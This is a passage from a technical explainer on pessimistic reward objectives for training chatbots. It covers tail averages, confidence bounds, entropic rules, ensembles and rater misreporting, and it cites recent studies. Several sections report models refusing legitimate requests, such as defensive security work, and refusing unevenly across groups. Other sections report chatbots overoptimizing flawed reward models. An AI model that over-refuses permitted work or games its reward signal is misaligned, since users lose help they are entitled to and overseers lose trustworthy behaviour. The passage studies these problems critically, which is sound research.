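Training on the worst tenth greatly improved the worst fifth of replies on harm and toxicity, with no visible loss across the worst four-fifths. Sentiment improved by 0.37 in the worst fifth but worsened by 0.10 across the worst four-fifths. That loss could be noise, because the sentiment scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 across five training runs. The table omits the full average, and its 80 percent column leaves out the best fifth of replies, where a cautious model might lose the most.

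The figures are also weak evidence because they contradict each other. Sentiment is supposed to be a probability, which can't exceed 1, but one model's worst fifth of replies averages 0.29 and its worst four-fifths average 0.89, so the replies in between would have to average 1.09. Similarly, for the model trained on the worst half, the full set of harm scores implies an average of 11.6 for the third-worst fifth of replies and only 9.8 for the next fifth, which should score at least as high. The columns can't all describe the same set of replies, so small differences between them deserve little trust. The improvements over the untrained model on harm and toxicity are too large to be explained by these inconsistencies.

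Even a reliable version of this table would not measure usefulness. The harm task scores replies only on harmlessness, so a model could do well by saying very little. Testing how much caution makes replies less useful requires a second score for helpfulness, as in the DPL experiment.

### Failures too rare to sample

Training on the worst replies works only if the sampled batches include bad ones. If a model fails once in 1,000 replies, 88 percent of batches of 128 replies contain no failure. The worst fraction of such a batch consists of mediocre replies, so the update improves those instead. As training makes failures rarer, the model learns from them less often.

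*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to generate low-scoring outputs that the main model could plausibly produce, then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. The main model also continues ordinary reinforcement learning on the average reward. RePULSe doesn't maximize a quantile or a tail average, but it addresses a difficulty those two objectives share.

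The first experiment with RePULSe used a problem small enough to calculate exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed one prompt with at most two tokens (words or parts of words), and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list made up mostly of swear words. With ordinary methods, the probability of a bad output fell quickly at the start of training and then barely moved, while with RePULSe it kept falling and ended much lower. Average reward was almost the same for every method.

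It is unsurprising that reducing bad outputs did not lower the average reward in this case. Once bad outputs are rare, removing them hardly changes the average, and the model has plenty of acceptable words to use instead. More generally, Zhao and colleagues observe that attempts to penalize low-reward outputs more heavily usually reduce average performance. They claim that in larger experiments RePULSe achieves a better trade-off between expected reward and the probability of bad outputs. RePULSe needs roughly twice the computation per update because both models have to generate samples, so they gave it half as many updates in their main comparisons.

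The search can find only outputs that the reward model scores badly, so it will miss a harm that averaging over hidden contexts conceals.

### When the tail comes from too few comparisons

A lower tail can also represent the designer's ignorance. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories, in which some trajectories appear much more often than others. A trajectory with a high score may have won only a few comparisons, and a standard reward model doesn't indicate how many comparisons a score is based on.

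Their method treats each comparison as a vote and estimates a beta distribution for the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. The distribution's two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. If both counts start at one, a trajectory that wins 8 of 10 comparisons gets a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while one that wins 80 of 100 gets a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Both won equally often, but the lower tail extends much further down for the first.

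Xu and colleagues use these distributions to fit a reward model that outputs a range of rewards, then train the agent on the average of the range's lower tail. In their maze example, the shorter routes are varied, so people have compared each one only a few times, while the longer routes are more uniform and each has been compared many times. The cautious agent takes a longer route because the evidence for it is better. The researchers report that their method outperformed the alternatives overall in maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst cases, and that it was also effective for fine-tuning language models.

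This result makes sense for an agent limited to a fixed dataset, where the highest scores are often flukes. But caution about limited data disappears as the data grow, even if people disagree completely. If 500 raters prefer a trajectory and 500 reject it, the estimated probability of winning is 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The distribution is narrow because the designer knows precisely how evenly people are split. In the painkiller example, Direct would win about 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons with Cautious, so its estimated probability of winning would be about 0.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.001. An agent that maximized the lower tail of that distribution would choose Direct.

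## What does subtracting a penalty for spread do?

The quantile and tail-average rules need a good estimate of an option's worst outcomes. A designer who knows only an option's mean utility and standard deviation can still make the agent cautious, by scoring the option with a lower confidence bound:

lower confidence bound of a = m(a) − k · σ(a)

Here σ(a) is the standard deviation of u(a, z) over hidden contexts, and the designer chooses k. The mean-and-variance version of DPL outputs a mean and a variance for every reply. In the painkiller example, the standard deviations are about 40.8 for Direct, 2.6 for Cautious and 0 for Decline.

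| k | Direct | Cautious | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 5.66 | 0 | Direct |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.40 | 0 | Cautious |
| 1 | −34.9 | 3.05 | 0 | Cautious |
| 2 | −75.7 | 0.44 | 0 | Cautious |
| 2.33 | −89.2 | −0.42 | 0 | Decline |

The agent picks Cautious for any k between about 0.006 and 2.2. Almost any penalty rules out Direct, because its mean is only 0.24 higher than Cautious's and its standard deviation is nearly 16 times as large.

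### What the bound guarantees

If an option's utilities follow a bell curve, k alone determines what share of them lies below the bound: 16 percent at k = 1, 5 percent at k = 1.64 and 1 percent at k = 2.33. The lower confidence bound is then a quantile. Direct's utilities look nothing like a bell curve, so these percentages don't apply to it.

Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with a finite standard deviation:

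share of contexts with utility at or below m − k·σ ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

To see why, let s = m − u be the shortfall from the mean, which has an average of 0 and an average square of σ². For any positive t, the average of (s + t)² is σ² + t². Wherever s is at least kσ, (s + t)² is at least (kσ + t)², so the share of contexts with a shortfall that large can't exceed (σ² + t²) / (kσ + t)². Setting t = σ/k reduces this bound to 1 / (1 + k²).

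This guarantee is much weaker than the one for bell curves. At k = 2.33, up to 16 percent of users could fall below the bound instead of 1 percent. To keep that share to at most 1 percent, the designer needs k = √99, about 9.95. Direct then scores exactly −400, the outcome that 1 percent of its users get, so no inequality that uses only the mean and standard deviation could be tighter. Cautious scores −20.3, slightly below its worst outcome, and the agent refuses to answer.

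### A penalty for good surprises

Suppose the designer adds an emergency phone number to Decline. The number is worth 100 to the 1 percent of users in dangerous contexts and nothing to anyone else, so the longer reply is never worse than a plain refusal. The longer reply's utility has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95. With k = 1, it scores about −9 and the plain refusal scores 0, so a rule meant to protect users in danger makes the agent leave out a number that would help them.

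At k = 1, any free chance of a gain scores below 0 if the gain's probability is less than one half, however large the gain, so the problem extends beyond rare windfalls.

The bound m − kσ is also the average utility after multiplying each context's probability by 1 − k·(u − m)/σ. For the phone number, the multiplier in dangerous contexts is 1 − 99/9.95 = −8.95, so a probability of 1 percent becomes about −9 percent, which no real adversary could impose.

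Of the four properties of coherence, the lower confidence bound fails only monotonicity, while the quantile fails only superadditivity. Monotonicity seems harder to give up, since without it an agent can turn down an option that is at least as good for everybody. One repair, which satisfies monotonicity for k up to 1, is to count only shortfalls below the mean when computing the standard deviation. At k = 1, this version gives the phone number a score of 0.005 and still picks Cautious over Direct and Decline. However, it can't be computed from just a mean and standard deviation, because they don't show which way the utilities spread.

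### An adversary who pays

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that avoids this defect. They are concerned with uncertainty about the reward of a reply, but the algebra is the same for hidden contexts. An adversary replaces the true distribution of contexts, P, with a worse one, Q. The tail average put a fixed limit on how far the adversary could raise any probability. Here the adversary can choose any Q but has to pay for the change:

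score of a = minimum over Q of [ average of u(a, z) under Q + β · KL(Q, P) ]

KL(Q, P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is 0 when Q = P and positive otherwise. RLHF uses the same measure to keep a chatbot near its starting model. A large β heavily penalizes moving Q away from P, which makes the agent less cautious.

The minimum has a simple form. Let A be the average of exp(−u/β) under P, and define a new distribution Q\* = P · exp(−u/β) / A, which gives more weight to contexts with low utility. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u = −β·log(Q\*/P) − β·log A. If we substitute this for u, the expression in brackets becomes

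β · KL(Q, Q\*) − β · log A

The first term is never negative and vanishes when Q = Q\*. The adversary therefore chooses Q\*, and what remains is the entropic rule:

entropic score of a = −β · log( average over z of exp(−u(a, z)/β) )

With β = 20, the adversary's best response to Cautious is to raise the probability of dangerous contexts from 1 to 3.6 percent. This lowers the mean to 4.99, and adding the adversary's penalty of 0.40 gives Cautious a score of 5.39. Against Direct, the adversary's best response is to make dangerous contexts almost certain, and Direct scores −308 even after the adversary's penalty of 92 is added.

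| β | Direct | Cautious | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −382 | −2.15 | 0 | Decline |
| 20 | −308 | 5.39 | 0 | Cautious |
| 1,000 | 4.94 | 5.66 | 0 | Cautious |
| 10,000 | 5.82 | 5.66 | 0 | Direct |

The agent picks Cautious for any β between about 4.7 and 3,600. At β = 20, the reply with the emergency number scores 0.2 and correctly ranks above a plain refusal.

### One formula for three rules

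Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are special cases or approximations of this one.

As β grows, the adversary faces a larger penalty for changing the distribution, so Q\* approaches P and the score approaches the mean. As β shrinks to 0, the score approaches the minimum. If the worst context has utility w and probability p, the average of exp(−u/β) lies between p·exp(−w/β) and exp(−w/β), so the score lies between w and w + β·log(1/p), and β·log(1/p) goes to 0 with β.

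For a bell curve, the average of exp(−u/β) is exp(−m/β + σ²/(2β²)), which gives

entropic score = m − σ² / (2β)

This is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which researchers had already used as a rule of thumb. For other distributions, these are the first two terms of a series whose next term, κ₃/(6β²), depends on how lopsided the distribution is. κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean and is negative when the long tail is on the low-utility side.

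Leaving out the later terms can make the result too high or too low. At β = 20, the variance formula gives Direct −36 instead of −308. At β = 4, it gives Cautious 4.8 instead of −2.15, so the agent answers where the exact rule would refuse. At β = 1, it gives Direct −826, although nobody gets less than −400. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this last problem with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect reply a high score and two a low one. For small β, the variance formula gives the reply a score below the lowest of the ten.

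They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small groups of reward models, because later terms are hard to estimate. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent. The advice is sensible when the errors are roughly symmetric, but it doesn't suit a rare harm, because the formula drops the lopsidedness that the designer mainly wanted to detect.

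The paper also derives an optimistic version, β·log(average of exp(u/β)), by treating high reward as evidence that a reply is the right one. Uncertainty then raises an option's score, and at β = 20 Direct beats Cautious by 9.8 to 5.8. The case for caution therefore depends on the decision to plan against an adversary, not on the algebra. The algebra also doesn't determine β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF for simplicity and acknowledge that the two play different roles. The KL weight controls how far a chatbot may move from its starting model, which has no obvious bearing on how much a user's liver damage should count.

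### Consistent but easily dominated by extreme harms

Because the logarithm is increasing, the entropic rule ranks options by the mean of −exp(−u/β), a concave function of utility. The rule therefore satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and a designer can apply it by transforming ratings with this function before fitting them by least squares. Dorka applied the same function to fitted percentiles, with λ in place of 1/β, to compute a reward for training a chatbot.

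An agent using the entropic rule also keeps to its plans. When the chatbot asked about symptoms, an agent using the tail average planned to give Cautious to users who reported a symptom, but declined when it met them. With the entropic rule at β = 20, Cautious scores 0.6 for those users and Decline scores 0, so the agent gives Cautious as planned. This consistency holds for any β, because averaging exp(−u/β) within groups and then across groups gives the overall average.

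Its weakness is that the exponential can give a very rare harm too much weight. When β is 20, a harm of 400 is 20 times β, and exp(20) is about 485 million. Even if only one user in a billion had the liver disease, Direct would score −1.8, less than a refusal, although its mean would be practically 10. The designer has to choose β with the largest plausible harm in mind and change it whenever the utility scale changes. Doubling every utility doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same β penalizes spread more heavily relative to the mean.

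### Penalties for disagreement between reward models

Most experiments with these formulas use a different kind of spread, the disagreement among several trained reward models, called an ensemble. To prevent overoptimization, in which a chatbot gives replies that score highly on a flawed reward model but that people would not like, researchers lower a reply's score when the models disagree about it.

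*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test that used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled pairs of replies, and the team trained five smaller reward models on the labels, changing only the random seed. In half of the settings, they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and used the gold model to judge the results.

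They first used the scores in best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually led to overoptimization, while selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not.

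In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance dropped noticeably. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial size when the chatbot was trained to maximize their mean, but rose by only about 20 percent when it was trained with a variance penalty.

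Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found much less benefit from caution. Using human preference data, they compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of the first kind started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the seed for reward training, while members of the second kind were pretrained separately. The table shows how often best-of-n replies beat the starting model's replies, according to a larger reward model. It covers the largest ensemble members, which have 3 billion parameters.

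| Score used | Summaries, shared pretraining | Summaries, separate pretraining | Assistant, shared pretraining | Assistant, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model achieved 85.3 percent on summaries and 77.9 percent on assistant replies. Separate pretraining helped under every rule, and the plain mean beat the other rules in all four columns. The cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with smaller models. With the smallest model, subtracting a standard deviation gave 73.1 percent and the mean gave 72.1 percent.

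The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Coste and colleagues found that caution helped most clearly with small reward models, flipped labels and very heavy optimization, where one ensemble member's error is most likely to decide the outcome. Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64 samples for summaries and 32 for assistant replies. Both studies measure average quality, so they provide little evidence about rare harms.

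Ensembles of models trained on comparisons also need a common zero for each prompt, which the comparisons don't supply. If two members both score one reply a point above another, but the first member gives the replies 5 and 4 and the second gives them −5 and −6, the standard deviation of each reply's scores is large even though the members agree completely on the comparison. Taking the minimum would return the second member's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

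### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several such errors by hand after reinforcement learning. Roughly half of the assistant's outputs became lists, compared with about 8 percent of replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and gave fewer numerical details when it was trained for factual accuracy. All five ensemble members rewarded these habits, so taking the minimum of their scores or subtracting the standard deviation wouldn't have removed them.

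They suggest this happens because reward models disagree about replies near the boundary between good and bad, but extrapolate the same way once the chatbot moves far from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that predict how an environment will change. Across five training seeds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error on familiar behaviour, but only 0.03 on random behaviour. These aren't reward models, but the result suggests that a penalty for disagreement may be least informative far from the training data, where a designer needs it most.

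One response is to make the members of the ensemble more different. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one copy of the chatbot on each. It uses a variant of DPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It then favours replies to which every copy gives a reasonably high probability, which amounts to taking the minimum over the ensemble.

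For a finite list of prompts and replies, they prove that the method can compete with a good policy as long as the data cover that one policy well. Ordinary DPO needs data that cover all policies, because a badly covered one may look better than it is. They also report improvements over DPO on chatbots with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Sampling takes longer when the copies disagree, since the method keeps drawing replies until it accepts one.

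Ensembles are one of several ways to estimate uncertainty from limited data, and they aren't clearly the best. RewardUQ compares three ensemble-style methods with a Bayesian one, which computes uncertainty from how well the training data cover a reply's features. The Bayesian method did best in most settings but not all, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison covers only the quality of the estimates, so it doesn't establish whether better estimates produce a better chatbot.

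### Alternatives to subtracting

Subtracting a penalty from each reply separately can be too cautious, because the reward function that is worst for one reply may be the best for another. A chatbot that mixes the two replies is then safer than either penalized score indicates, as with the coin toss between replies that suit different groups. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead have an adversary choose one reward function for all the chatbot's replies, from a region around the fitted one. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each reply separately, and they report better results on two standard datasets, including in human-assisted evaluations.

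Other methods make uncertain scores count for less instead of making them lower. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, start from a training method that compares each reply with others to the same prompt. In their example, a bloated reply gets a mistaken score of 20 and pushes the group's average up to 9, so a good reply with a score of 8 counts as below average. They multiply each reply's influence by

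variance of real quality / (variance of real quality + error variance of this score)

If real quality has a variance of 4 and a score's error variance is 12, the reply has a quarter of its usual influence. The error variance is calculated from a range that should contain 90 percent of ratings. This method explained 54 percent of the variation in human helpfulness ratings, compared with 40 percent for an ensemble, when each was tested on the half of ratings where it was most confident. But the reported results measure prediction, and Pan and colleagues leave wider tests of chatbot training to future work.

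*Judging the Judges* (2026) goes further with a method for training with two language-model judges. When the judges' ratings of a reply differ by more than a set fraction of the rating scale, the method replaces the reply's reward with the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages the reply.

Ignoring a reply in this way protects against an unreliable score, but not against harm. A chatbot that already tends to answer with Direct will keep doing so if training ignores that reply. With a perfect fit, Pan and colleagues' method would instead treat Direct as an excellent reply with a certain score, because a range that covers 90 percent of Direct's ratings can consist of the single value 10.

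### When reward models agree on an average

Disagreement within an ensemble reflects limited data, one of the three kinds of spread, not variation across hidden contexts. Suppose a designer trains five reward models by least squares on the same large set of painkiller ratings. Each model converges to 5.9 for Direct and 5.66 for Cautious. For each answer, the standard deviation of the five scores is close to 0 and the minimum is close to the mean, so every rule in this section picks Direct when applied to the ensemble. Training the models on the same dataset hides even the effects of limited data. If a sample of 100 raters includes nobody with liver disease, all five models give Direct a 10.

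Training the models on separate subsets helps while data are scarce. With five subsets of 100 raters each, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one subset contains two or more dangerous cases, so its model values Direct at 1.8 or less. The minimum over the five models then favours Cautious. But with a million raters in each subset, the five values for Direct would typically lie within 0.1 of 5.9, and the agent would go back to Direct. The extra data gives the designer a more precise estimate of the average but doesn't make users with liver disease any safer.

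Coste and colleagues' flipped labels don't test this problem either. Random flips imitate careless raters rather than a minority with different needs, so the original preference order is still correct.

Evidence from image labelling also suggests that models can agree where people don't. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares disagreement between eight vision models with disagreement between human annotators, and finds a correlation of only 0.315. All eight models agreed on 83.5 percent of images, but people's views of those images ranged from unanimous to completely divided. Labelling an image is different from judging a reply, but training for either task has the same flaw if it reduces several people's answers to one label.

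Some recent work measures the two kinds of spread separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses an ensemble to measure uncertainty due to limited data and three simulated annotators to measure human disagreement, and gives each its own weight in the discount. In content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) estimates human disagreement by asking a model several narrower questions about the same item. The spread of the answers captured disagreement that the model's confidence in a single answer missed.

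*DARC* (2026) comes closest to the problem of hidden context. It applies lower confidence bounds and the entropic rule to how satisfied different raters would be with each candidate reply. Its bounds are on average satisfaction, so they use the standard error, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. With k = 1 and 10,000 ratings, Direct would score 5.49 and Cautious 5.63. With 100,000, Direct would score 5.77 and win. The entropic rule's penalty doesn't shrink in this way, because it depends on how satisfaction varies between raters.

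Multiple ratings of one reply are usually unavailable when a chatbot is in use, so DARC instead uses the variation in a reward model's scores under small perturbations, and checks this against held-out human disagreement. Any such substitute should be checked because if a reward model has learned only that Direct is worth 5.9, perturbing it will produce scores near 5.9, with no sign of the −400.

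## What does caution cost overall, and how can the cost be reduced?

Pessimistic rules give up mean utility for protection in bad contexts. In the painkiller example, choosing Cautious instead of Direct lowers mean utility by 0.24 points per user, and refusing to answer lowers it by 5.9. The agent loses utility this way at every decision, so a designer who judges decisions one at a time can end up with an agent far more cautious than intended.

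### Many decisions at once

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 users whose health conditions are independent. Direct totals 5,900 on average and Cautious 5,660. The standard deviation of a total grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, which makes it about 1,290 for Direct and 82 for Cautious. For a single decision, a lower confidence bound favours Cautious once k exceeds about 0.006. For the total, it does so only when

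k > (5,900 − 5,660) / (1,290 − 82) ≈ 0.2

A designer who sets k at 0.1 therefore gets Cautious every time by applying it to each user separately, but gets Direct by applying it to the total. The threshold rises with the square root of the number of users, reaching about 0.6 for 10,000 users and 2 for 100,000. The 10 percent tail average changes more slowly and switches to Direct only at roughly 78,000 users.

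Pooling changes the agent's choice under only some rules. Under the worst-case rule, the agent still refuses, because the worst possible total for 1,000 users is 1,000 times the worst outcome for one. Under the entropic rule, the agent makes the same choice for a million users as for one if the decisions are independent and β is fixed. The average of exp(−total/β) is then the product of the separate averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the score of the total is the sum of the individual scores.

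Pooling also fails when one hidden context governs every decision. If there is a 1 percent chance that the drug is dangerous for everybody, Direct's total has a standard deviation of about 40,800 instead of 1,290, and the threshold for k stays at 0.006. Real cases often fall in between. If the utilities of any two users have a correlation of ρ, then for n users

variance of total = n · σ² · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

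With ρ = 0.01 for both replies, the threshold is 0.06 for 1,000 users and never exceeds 0.063, however many users there are, so even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of pooling.

All the decisions share the same learned utility. If its training data missed the users with liver disease, it overrates Direct in every conversation, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Pooling also doesn't help the ten or so users in every 1,000 who suffer the full harm.

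### Estimating a tail from few ratings

An average over the worst fraction α of n ratings uses only about α·n of them. With 1,000 ratings, the worst 10 percent contains 100 ratings, the worst 1 percent contains 10, and the worst 0.1 percent contains one. If ratings vary about as much inside the tail as elsewhere, estimating the average of the worst 1 percent as precisely as the overall mean takes roughly 100 times as many ratings.

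A harm concentrated in one rare context can make the problem worse. When dangerous contexts have a frequency of p, and p is below α, Direct's tail average is

10 − 410 · p / α

Its mean is 10 − 410·p, so an error in p moves the tail average 1/α times as far as it moves the mean. At α = 10 percent, estimating the tail average as precisely as the mean takes 100 times as many ratings, not the ten times you might expect from the size of the tail. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses a similar example to explain why errors about how often bad outcomes occur do so much harm to an agent that maximizes a tail average.

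However, a designer needs only enough precision to choose between the options. With 1,000 ratings, Direct's 10 percent tail average of −31 has a standard error of about 13, and its mean of 5.9 has a standard error of about 1.3. Cautious leads by 33.6 on the tail average, so the designer can be fairly confident that Direct has the worse tail. Direct leads by only 0.24 on the mean, which is too small a gap to show which reply has the higher mean. Lack of data is a serious obstacle when two options have similar tails, or when α is so small that hardly any ratings fall in the tail.

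### False and exaggerated ratings

A tail average can magnify the effect of a false rating by up to 1/α. Ni and Lai studied this for an agent that makes K attempts at a task. After each attempt, a rater labels whether it was better than a fixed reference attempt. The agent learns from these labels, but an adversary can flip up to C of them.

Ni and Lai prove an upper limit on how much tail-average reward the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. When the agent knows how its environment behaves, the limit has two main terms, one for ordinary learning that is proportional to √(K/α) and one for the flipped labels that is proportional to C/α. Lowering α from 100 to 1 percent multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100. Actual losses can be smaller, because the limit is a guarantee for one algorithm, not a minimum loss for all algorithms.

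The algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when the agent has little other evidence about the features involved, because a false label does the most damage then. In a small simulation with 6,000 attempts, α at 20 percent and 20 flipped labels, it lost between 2,603 and 2,700 points, depending on the kind of attack. A version that allowed for flipped labels but weighted all comparisons equally lost between 5,367 and 5,505. A third version, which ignored possible flips, could lose less than either of these when the manipulation was mild, but with 80 flips its confidence range no longer contained the true reward in any trial.

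Raters can also have reasons to exaggerate. Suppose 999 raters value reply X at 3 and reply Y at 6, while one rater values X at 5 and Y at 4. With honest ratings, the mean, the 10 percent tail average and the worst-case rule all pick Y. The dissenting rater can change the choice to X by reporting a low enough value for Y:

| Rule | Report for Y that changes the choice |
|---|---|
| Mean | Below −2,992 |
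| 10% tail average | Below −294 |
| Worst case | Below 3 |

Under the worst-case rule, a tiny exaggeration by one person overrules everyone else. A rating scale from −10 to 10 limits how much harm a person can report, whether the report is true or false. This would prevent someone who exaggerates from changing the choice under the mean or the 10 percent tail average, but not under the worst-case rule.

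*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences both under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a chatbot for the worst-off group, and under a method that maximizes a pessimistic estimate of average welfare. In the paper's worst case for the second method, a single rater makes the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

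Completely removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce average welfare. An existing theorem about voting implies that a rule under which nobody ever gains by lying must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that with ten raters, any such rule achieves at most a tenth of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

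One proposed compromise estimates each rater's preferences with a margin for error, takes the median across raters for each feature, and plans for the worst result within those margins. A rater whose report is already above or below the median can't move the median by exaggerating further in that direction. Under additional assumptions about the available policies, raters gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best average utility as raters and data increase. But a median, like the quantile rule, also ignores honest reports of rare harm.

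### Refusal as the default

Pessimistic rules lower the scores of uncertain options, so they work best when the agent has a default option whose value the designer knows. In the painkiller example, Decline is that default because it is worth 0 to everyone. If every option is uncertain, the agent may pick the one with the most data, even when a less familiar option is better.

A fixed reference, like the one in Ni and Lai's study, lets an agent measure every utility from a common zero. When contexts are hidden, this is safe only if the reference is worth the same in every context. The value of a refusal may vary, since some users can get the answer elsewhere and others depend on the chatbot.

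Small errors in the default's value can change the choice. At the 5 percent level, Decline's tail average is only 0.8 above Cautious's. If being refused leaves each user 1 point worse off, through wasted time or a missed treatment, the agent should answer instead.

Recent studies suggest that refusals often leave users worse off. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them. The rates were highest for securing systems (43.8 percent) and analysing malware (34.3 percent), where a defender under attack needs help most. These figures come from automatic phrase matching and include vague answers as well as outright refusals.

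Refusing more doesn't reliably make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The table gives three of the models on one benchmark:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
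|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

The burden of refusals also falls unevenly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latino people. A designer who assigns refusals a utility of 0 for everyone would miss this difference.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on biology research requests, written in sets of three that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Refusal rates on the same requests ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. Grok 4.20 was the best at refusing the riskier requests while answering the harmless ones, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The researchers work at a company in this field. Even the requests in their riskiest main category have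 a legitimate research purpose, so a high refusal rate there isn't necessarily correct.

These studies measure the downsides of refusals but don't show that pessimistic training caused the refusals. They distinguish between reducing harm by refusing more requests of every kind and reducing it by getting better at telling which requests are dangerous. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured both for 13 models by changing the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The changes mainly affected how willing the models were to refuse. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering.

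If a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart stays fixed at 2.4 on their scale, roughly the level they report, moving from the answering prompts to the refusing prompts raises correct refusals from about 74 to 82 percent and mistaken refusals from about 4 to 7 percent. The results for the newest models are less certain, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt. Raising k or lowering α is similar to changing the prompt, because the agent makes more errors of one kind to make fewer of the other, without learning anything about the user.

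### When every reply scores zero

Extreme pessimism can also leave an agent with no guidance. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) constructs a case in which scoring each reply by its minimum over all plausible rewards gives every reply the same score. The uncertainty there is about which reward function is true, but the calculation is the same as for hidden contexts.

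In their case, each prompt has two possible replies, and a reply is either good (1) or bad (0). On every prompt but one, the first reply is certain to be good and the second may be either. On the exceptional prompt the roles are reversed, and nobody knows in advance which prompt that is. For a prompt that the training data didn't cover, the plausible rewards include these two:

| Possibility | First reply | Second reply |
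|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 1 | 0 |
| The exceptional prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

The pessimistic agent is indifferent, although the simple policy of always picking the first reply does well, making a mistake on at most one prompt. If that prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data, and the agent can learn the exception. If it is rare, the mistake seldom matters. Taking the minimum discards this information because it gives one possible exception as much weight as the general pattern.

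A less extreme rule keeps some of it. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the new prompt is the exceptional one. The 10 percent tail average is then 0.9 for the first reply and 0 for the second. When α is 1 percent or less, both replies score 0 again.

Hanneke and colleagues' remedy is to learn which of two replies is better and then hold a tournament among the candidates. Suppose there are G good replies and B bad ones, and the learner judges every pair of a good and a bad reply correctly. Each good reply beats all the bad ones, so it wins at least B contests. Each bad reply loses to all the good ones, so it wins at most B − 1. The reply with the most wins must therefore be good. The method needs only reliable comparisons, not a safe score for any single reply.

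Despite this result, pessimism works when some reply is good under every plausible reward, though it can't choose when there is no such reply. In another of their examples, the replies have a fixed order and are good up to an unknown cut-off. If any candidate is good, the earliest one is, so the pessimistic rule picks it. Learning one good-or-bad label for each reply in advance and then maximizing it fails in this example.

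### Finding out the context

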